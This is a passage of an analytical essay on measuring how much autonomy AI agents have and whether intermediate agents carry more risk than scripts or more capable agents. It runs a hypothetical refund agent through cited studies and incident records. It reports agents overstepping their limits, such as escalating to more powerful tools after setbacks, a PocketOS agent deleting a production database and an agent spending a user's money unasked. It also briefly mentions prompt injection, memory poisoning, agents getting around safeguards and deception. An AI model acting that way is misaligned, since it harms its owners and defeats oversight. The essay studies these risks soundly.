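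Another error is to count an agent's tools instead of checking what they can access and change. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) built a test environment from ten real MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents, which together supplied 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases and personal data. A builder who counted only the ten connections would miss most of these tools, and one who counted all 122 still wouldn't know what each could change. If the shop replaced its order lookup with a general database connection, the refund agent would still have three tools, but it might also be able to change prices and delete orders.

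Builders may also treat a prompt as an enforced limit. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted their agents both through prompts and by limiting their tools, but only limiting the tools makes an action impossible. Suppose the refund agent's instructions include "Never promise a customer more than $100", and the manager lists this among the shop's safeguards. The instruction makes such a promise less likely, but it can be lost in compaction, and the email tool will send whatever text it receives. An engineer can tell the two kinds of limit apart by calling each tool directly, without the model, on a test account. The software should hold a refund of $101, but the email tool would send a message promising $400.

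Typical runs are a poor guide to how much autonomy an agent is permitted, because most permissions go unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which automate tasks for programmers, had more access than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but agents, unlike scripts, may start to use spare permissions when something goes wrong. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that many quickly turned to more powerful tools after a setback, even when a weaker tool would have been enough. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so at rates below 10%. Six of the eleven exceeded 30%, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, which seems to cite the same test.

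A small sample of ordinary claims can easily miss such behaviour. Suppose the refund agent does something unintended in one claim out of 500. If the manager reads 200 claims chosen at random, she has about a 67% chance (0.998²⁰⁰) of seeing no example. At 50 claims a day, the agent would do it about three times a month.

The last error is to assume that settings stay as they were at launch. *MCP-38* describes how tool servers request more permissions as they gain features and keep them after the features are removed. Users change settings too. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, turn on automatic approval more often. Suppose the shop raises the approval threshold to $250 in December to clear a backlog and forgets to lower it. In March, its written policy still sets the limit at $100, but the agent pays a $240 claim that nobody has seen.

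Some builders knowingly grant an agent more permissions than it needs, because narrow permissions take work to set up and can interrupt the agent's work with requests for access. These builders have accepted a risk, perhaps unwisely, but they aren't mistaken about what the agent can do. This is another reason why figures on unused permissions can't replace a study of builders' beliefs.

### Inspecting the code

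An outsider can assess an agent's autonomy from its source code, without relying on its builder's description. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, rating each of five attributes at one of three levels. Two attributes concern impact: the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the software directs the agent's interactions, how it involves people, and how well people can observe the system.

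Their raters looked for particular settings in applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft. One setting, for example, determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only before it finishes, or never. Another determines whether code runs in a container, which keeps it from directly changing the host computer. Three researchers rated ten applications. Eight received the highest level for actions because they could run arbitrary code. Seven received the highest level for human involvement because their agents never consulted the user. Most developers had kept the framework's default settings, but one application consistently overrode the default that ran code in a container.

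The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which a standard setting doesn't reveal. The method was therefore least reliable for the attribute most directly relevant to an agent's reach.

The refund agent doesn't run on AutoGen, but the five attributes still apply.

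| Attribute | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Middle | It has three ready-made tools and can't run code |
| Environment | Lower | It can't browse the internet or change the computer it runs on |
| Orchestration | Middle | It chooses its steps, up to a limit on rounds |
| Human involvement | Middle | Staff approve refunds above $100 and nothing else |
| Observability | Middle | The software keeps logs, but staff have no live display |

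This profile would also fit an agent that reserves library books. It doesn't reflect the $5,000 a day that the refund agent could pay out in small refunds, because the environment attribute concerns the computer the agent runs on, and the money leaves through the payment provider. The profile also gives human involvement a middle rating, even though nobody is involved in most claims.

Reading the code would still show whether the $100 threshold is in the software or only in the prompt, which watching the agent can't. It would also reveal if someone had raised the threshold to $250. But reading the code can't predict which late claims the agent will pay, because that depends on the model's output. Feng and colleagues make the related criticism that code alone doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact.

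### Measuring from traces

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used traces from agent benchmarks to calculate what they call autonomy. They divided each trace into small meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts on a slide, and measured a task's complexity by how many steps it contained. An agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity at which it succeeds often enough:

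autonomy = max{*k* : *SR*(*k*) ≥ *H*}

Here *SR*(*k*) is the success rate on tasks of complexity *k*, and *H* is a threshold such as 80%. To check the complexity measure, the researchers had a language model compare pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels. It judged the task from the higher level more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 95% of two-step claims, 88% of three-step claims and 70% of four-step claims. With *H* at 80%, its autonomy is 3. If the shop then required staff to approve every payment, the score would still be 3, because the model would handle the same claims equally well. The formula therefore measures capability rather than autonomy. It can also overrate an uneven agent because it takes the maximum. An agent would score 5 if it passed at five steps, even if it failed at three.

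The score is useful for deciding which tasks to delegate, as Wang and colleagues propose. If an agent scores below the threshold on a whole task, they suggest dividing the task into simpler parts.

Traces could measure exercised autonomy more directly. From its log, the shop could count the refunds that no person approved, add up their value, and check how many fell outside the 30-day limit. In the hypothetical month above, the shop would have found the 14 late claims this way, but not the email promises, which the agent had not yet made.

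### Disclosures and certificates

Buyers often have neither the code nor the traces and must rely on what the seller publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects such information on 30 widely used agents. It has 45 fields for each, including the agent's level of autonomy, which actions need approval, and whether there is an emergency stop. The index is based on public documents and demonstrations, with no experiments on the agents' behaviour.

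Of 240 fields on safety, 135 had no public information, and developers had published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies provided substantive comments. A safeguard may exist even where a field is empty, but a buyer can't count on one that nobody has described. Even a full entry mostly records what the developer intends or claims. The index also leaves out internal and single-purpose systems, so it wouldn't list the refund agent.

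Even published autonomy levels need careful reading, because the scales don't match. The index equates intermediate autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale with level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, which is inconsistent with the refund agent's placement at level 4.

Feng and colleagues propose certifying an agent's level of autonomy through outside testing instead of relying on the developer's word. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a given level and no higher. A government agency, non-profit or company would run private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passed.

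An evaluator can check that an agent's autonomy is no higher than certified by trying to get around the code that holds refunds above $100. But where the level depends on the model's judgement, an agent that asked for approval in every test may still fail to ask about the next unusual claim. Changes to the agent would invalidate the certificate only if someone reported them. A shop that forgot to lower its threshold in January would probably also forget to report changes.

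### Deciding what an agent may do

Some companies now rate an agent's capability and its permissions separately. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores each of twelve properties from 1 to 3, including autonomy, authority to act, reach and reversibility. A single 3 places the agent in the highest risk tier, so low scores on other properties can't offset a dangerous one.

The refund agent can't reverse its payments, and irreversible actions score 3, so it belongs in the highest tier. Yet ARC's illustration gives a typical agent for payments and claims a 1 for both authority and reversibility, which puts it in the middle tier. The scoring table defines a 1 for authority as "read-only or advisory" and gives full authority over transactions a 3. The scores are only illustrative, and the framework acknowledges that scoring is subjective. But a busy shop can underrate an agent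 whose job sounds routine, as the framework's developers seem to have done here.

Zheng and colleagues use two five-level scales, C1 to C5 for capability and A1 to A5 for the autonomy an organisation allows. The assessor first rates capability, which sets the highest autonomy level allowed. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the assessor lowers the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person starts every task, the system needs a redesign.

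One of their examples is an agent that finds and repairs gaps in ExxonMobil's drilling data. They rate it C4 because it can plan the steps towards a broad goal, but the company allows it only A3, under supervision, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The software passes each user's identity through to the tools and limits how many times the agent can loop. These controls matter because the allowed level on a form records only what the company intends. The paper includes no logs showing how the system behaves in use.

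The refund agent is probably C3, since it can reason, call tools and complete tasks that people define. That limits it to A3, where each action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the harm. A $45 refund goes out without approval, and nobody at the shop can reverse it. Unless the $100 threshold counts as limiting the harm, the shop is running a C3 agent at A4, where people set goals and constraints but don't approve individual actions. Holding each refund for 48 hours and checking the pending payments would bring the agent back to A3.

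## Whether intermediate agents are riskier than scripts or more capable agents

A shop whose refund agent runs with too little oversight could tighten the agent's limits, go back to a script, or buy a more capable agent. The last two would reduce operational risk if that risk is highest for intermediate agents, those with enough freedom to make mistakes but too little judgement to avoid them.

### The argument for a peak in the middle

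The argument has four premises:

1. Scripts have no discretion, so they can't misjudge a case.
2. Intermediate agents have discretion but judge their own limits poorly.
3. Builders don't reduce these agents' reach to match their judgement.
4. More capable agents judge their limits better.

The conclusion is that intermediate agents carry more operational risk than either scripts or more capable agents.

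The refund claim for the lamp that arrived 33 days ago makes it look plausible that intermediate agents are riskier than scripts or more capable agents, because only the intermediate agent might refund both lamps when one is broken. But this is only one example, and it assumes that the script works as its programmer intended.

### Knight Capital

Scripts have no discretion by definition, but they can still cause large losses. On 1 August 2012, conventional trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

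Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A function called Power Peg had once done this job, using a counter to stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's switch. A technician copied the code to seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When orders using that switch arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders long after the customers' orders were complete.

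In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades. The loss averaged roughly $115 per trade, not much more than the refund agent's $90 mistake, but the software was making about 1,500 trades a second. A language model usually needs seconds to choose one action, so an agent could hardly repeat an error at that rate unless it wrote and ran its own script.

Knight's supervision failed too. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. One account filling up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block new orders. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there as well. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

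The script's lack of discretion did not prevent the error or its repetition. It also meant the software could not stop when the results made no sense. A person, or an agent with reasonable judgement, might have questioned making another million trades for an order that was already complete.

Still, one extreme loss doesn't show that scripts are riskier on average. Knight Capital's software normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, so its loss per order over the years may have been small. The loss does show that software without discretion can be unsafe, but a supporter of the four-premise argument can accept that and still hold that scripts usually lose less.

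### Poor judgement and excessive reach

The second premise has the best support. In tests, agents overestimated their chances of success and often guessed when they should have asked. But some of those agents ran on the strongest models of their time, so the results also weaken the claim that more capable agents judge better.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the builder. The owner of the PocketOS agent had left it access to a credential that could delete a production database, whereas the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had deliberately restricted what their agents could do. If a shop gives its agent three narrow tools, caps the total it can pay and delays every refund, it has largely matched the agent's reach to its judgement, and the argument no longer applies to that agent. The argument therefore concerns a way of deploying intermediate agents that builders can avoid.

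It is unknown how many builders avoid it. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 public reports of agent failures, attacks and vulnerabilities. They tried to record which tools each agent could use, but had to enter "unknown" for all 487. The reports also contained too little information about authority, reversibility and financial loss to analyze these factors.

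### Do more capable agents judge better?

Because no existing product is a fully capable agent, the useful comparison is between weaker and stronger agents that companies can actually buy.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 general tasks involving web browsing and files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, including refunds and cancellations. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

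The newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, and they broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. They were also better at distinguishing their successes from their failures in customer service, but not in the general tasks, where some of the most recent models were worse. All the models often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed it on another, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

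Customer service is closer to the refund agent's work, and the evidence there mostly supports the fourth premise. But incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, the sample was only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations. Highly capable agents also caused real intrusions into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, so better execution doesn't guarantee that an agent stays within its limits. More capable agents seem to have better judgement in some respects, but how much better varies with the task.

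### A model of the loss per task

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A company that buys a better agent will probably give it longer tasks and watch it less. A simple model shows how these changes can cancel out the benefit of better judgement:

loss per task = decisions × error rate × share uncaught × loss per error

The share uncaught is the proportion of errors that nobody stops before they do damage. The numbers below are invented, and each uncaught error counts as one unit of damage.

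| Agent | Decisions per task | Error rate per decision | Share uncaught | Loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 10 | 2% | 50% | 0.1 |
| More capable, very few errors | 50 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.045 |
| More capable, somewhat more errors | 50 | 0.5% | 90% | 0.225 |

With an error rate of 0.1%, the more capable agent loses less than half as much per task as the intermediate one. With an error rate of 0.5%, it loses more than twice as much, even though each of its decisions is only a quarter as likely to be wrong. The two agents lose the same amount when 50 × error rate × 0.9 = 0.1, or at an error rate of about 0.22%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below that, a company would need about 1,350 correct decisions in a row, assuming that errors are independent.

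The comparison also depends on what counts as a task. If the more capable agent's 50 decisions replace five jobs of 10 decisions each, the intermediate agent would lose 0.5 units on the same work, so the more capable agent loses less even at an error rate of 0.5%. But if the company gives the more capable agent work that no agent did before, its 0.225 units are an additional loss. Two managers with the same figures could disagree about which agent is riskier because one counts losses per task and the other per decision.

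The most doubtful assumption is that each error causes the same loss. If the more capable agent also has more reach, its errors may cause greater losses. At an error rate of 0.1%, it becomes the riskier agent if its average error causes more than about 2.2 times the loss of the intermediate agent's.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the severity of agent failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $10 and the other costs $100,000. The true average is about $110, but a shop that has seen 200 errors has an 82% chance of having seen no expensive ones, so it would probably estimate the average at $10.

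Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity in much the same way. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score so that good averages elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. But they score the worst violations as only four times as bad as the mildest. Deleting a shop's order database could easily cost thousands of times more than refunding one extra lamp.

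The model doesn't work for scripts, because a script makes no decisions of its own and the formula therefore puts its loss at zero. Counting every action the software takes would help, but an average error rate would still poorly describe Knight's software, which worked correctly on most days and then made the same error millions of times in one morning.

### The view that risk rises with autonomy

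Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users hand over more control, rather than peaking at intermediate levels of autonomy. They also argue that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones.

They describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths, and at the third it chooses which function to call and with what inputs. The fourth is a multi-step agent that decides what to do next and whether to continue. The fifth is a fully autonomous agent that writes and runs new code. The refund agent is at the fourth level.

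Their main reason is that an agent that writes its own code can create functions its developers never considered, and may find a way around a safeguard. Up to the fourth level, developers decide which functions exist, so they can prevent an agent from contacting third parties, for example.

Mitchell and colleagues drew on research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports to examine how autonomy affects 14 values. They found that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. The possible benefits for efficiency, assistance and the relevance of results also grow. A more autonomous agent can save more time, but people may spend that time tracing a long chain of errors.

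This assessment rests on reasoning and includes no measured losses. One of its historical examples is a false alarm in 1980, when warning systems showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different systems. The example is a good argument for keeping people involved, but the fault lay in conventional computers, so it is weak evidence on whether more autonomous software is riskier.

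Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, also associate higher autonomy with greater risk. They rate agents that follow predefined scripts as a low security risk and describe new threats at each level above them. For instance, agents with limited memory and planning are open to prompt injection, and agents that coordinate several tools can misuse them or act on memories that an attacker has corrupted. But a longer list of threats doesn't necessarily mean greater expected harm, because one common failure can do more harm than five rare ones. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites the finding that risk increases with autonomy but doesn't measure it independently.

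### How both views could be partly right

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much control people give up, while in the four-premise argument, systems are ranked by how well they judge their own limits. The PocketOS agent's deletion of the database fits both views. The agent could write and run code, which places it at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but it acted with the poor judgement of an intermediate agent.

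Another difference is that the four-premise argument is about risk alone, whereas Mitchell and colleagues weigh risk against benefit. A semi-autonomous refund agent could lose more money than a script and still be the better choice, because it settles honest claims that the script would refuse. The two sides do disagree about whether a system with more autonomy than today's intermediate agents would be safer or more dangerous.

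Whether intermediate agents are riskier than scripts or more capable agents probably depends on the kind of risk. The table presents a hypothesis based on how these systems work, and nobody appears to have measured all four kinds on the same scale.

| Kind of risk | What increases it | Where it is probably highest |
|---|---|---|
| One fault repeated at great speed | Fast actions and no automatic stop | Scripts |
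| A misjudged case | Discretion without good judgement | Intermediate agents |
| Hijacking through hidden instructions | Untrusted text and broad reach | Agents with the most reach |
| Getting around limits that people set | Skill at finding other routes | The most capable agents |

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues judged in July 2025 that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that weren't capable enough, rather than from agents capable of strategic deception. They gave this judgement, which was not a measurement, as their reason for concentrating on unreliable agents. If they were right, cases that agents misjudged posed more risk at the time than the dangers specific to highly capable agents. That balance can change, and they advised organisations to keep watching for deception as models improve.

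For the refund agent, misjudged claims are probably the largest risk, since its tools are narrow and it can't run code. A better model with the same tools and the same $100 threshold would probably reduce the shop's losses, as the four-premise argument predicts. If the shop also gave the new model a command shell and stopped reviewing its work, the risks that worry Mitchell and colleagues would grow. Rabanser and colleagues similarly conclude that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

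### What incident counts can't show

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases as either low or high autonomy. They counted 453 as low autonomy because the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy because the agent took the lead.

The higher number of incidents with low-autonomy systems doesn't mean that they are more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that people completed a billion tasks with low-autonomy systems and 10 million with high-autonomy ones. The rates would be about 0.45 and 24 incidents per million tasks, so the high-autonomy systems would fail more than 50 times as often. If the numbers of tasks were equal, the low-autonomy systems would fail almost twice as often. Nobody has published the real numbers of tasks, and the researchers draw no conclusions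 from the difference in incident counts.

The counts are also incomplete. When the researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, 23 qualified. At that rate, the two databases contain roughly 230 more such incidents. News coverage adds another bias, because a deleted company database is more likely to be reported than a $90 refund that should have been $45.

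The study compares only two groups, so even perfect counts couldn't show whether risk peaks at intermediate autonomy, which would take at least three. It excludes scripts, and its high-autonomy group combines intermediate agents with more capable ones.

The study is more useful for showing how failures change. All 12 of its failure types occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. In one type, the agent does more than its user asked. At low autonomy, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She could discard the picture. At high autonomy, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent about $31 of the journalist's money on a dozen.

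Kumar and colleagues use four autonomy labels, so their data could in principle show a peak. The table covers the 336 reports in which an agent based on generative AI took the action. The last column adjusts for how the reports became public, using all 487 reports.

| Autonomy in the incident | Reports | Reports with real harm | Share with real harm | Adjusted share, all 487 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
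| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 8% | 42% |
| Needs approval | 25 | 2 | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 | 54% | 45% |

The unadjusted shares, which seem to support the view that risk rises with autonomy, are shares of published reports, and researchers often publish a weakness before it has hurt anyone. Of the 83 reports about assistants, 76 are such disclosures and demonstrations, and only one of the 76 involved real harm. More than half of the reports about fully autonomous agents came from actual attacks and failures, most of which did harm.

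The adjustment estimates what each share would be if all four groups had the same mix of sources. With it, most of the upward trend disappears, and semi-autonomous agents have the lowest share. This is weak evidence against a peak in the middle, because among the 336 reports, the group that needs approval contains only one actual attack and one failure without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues warn that such small numbers can't support a firm adjustment.

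Kumar and colleagues' autonomy labels don't measure capability. They class a simple bot from 2022 as fully autonomous because it published posts without anyone approving them, but a much more capable coding agent from 2025 as semi-autonomous because a user had given it a task. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have affected what they collected and how they classified it.

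Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so its count is a lead for researchers to check rather than evidence of how often agents fail. Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. The two counts may differ because the collections define a case differently, and neither collection includes how many agents were in use or how many tasks they completed.

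A shop could make a fairer comparison by running last month's 1,500 claims through the script, its present agent and a more capable agent, with payments and emails switched off, and having experienced staff judge every decision. This would show how many decisions each system makes on the same work, and its error rate. The shop could then plant some of the wrong decisions in the staff's normal queue to see how many go uncaught. The test would probably still miss rare disasters.
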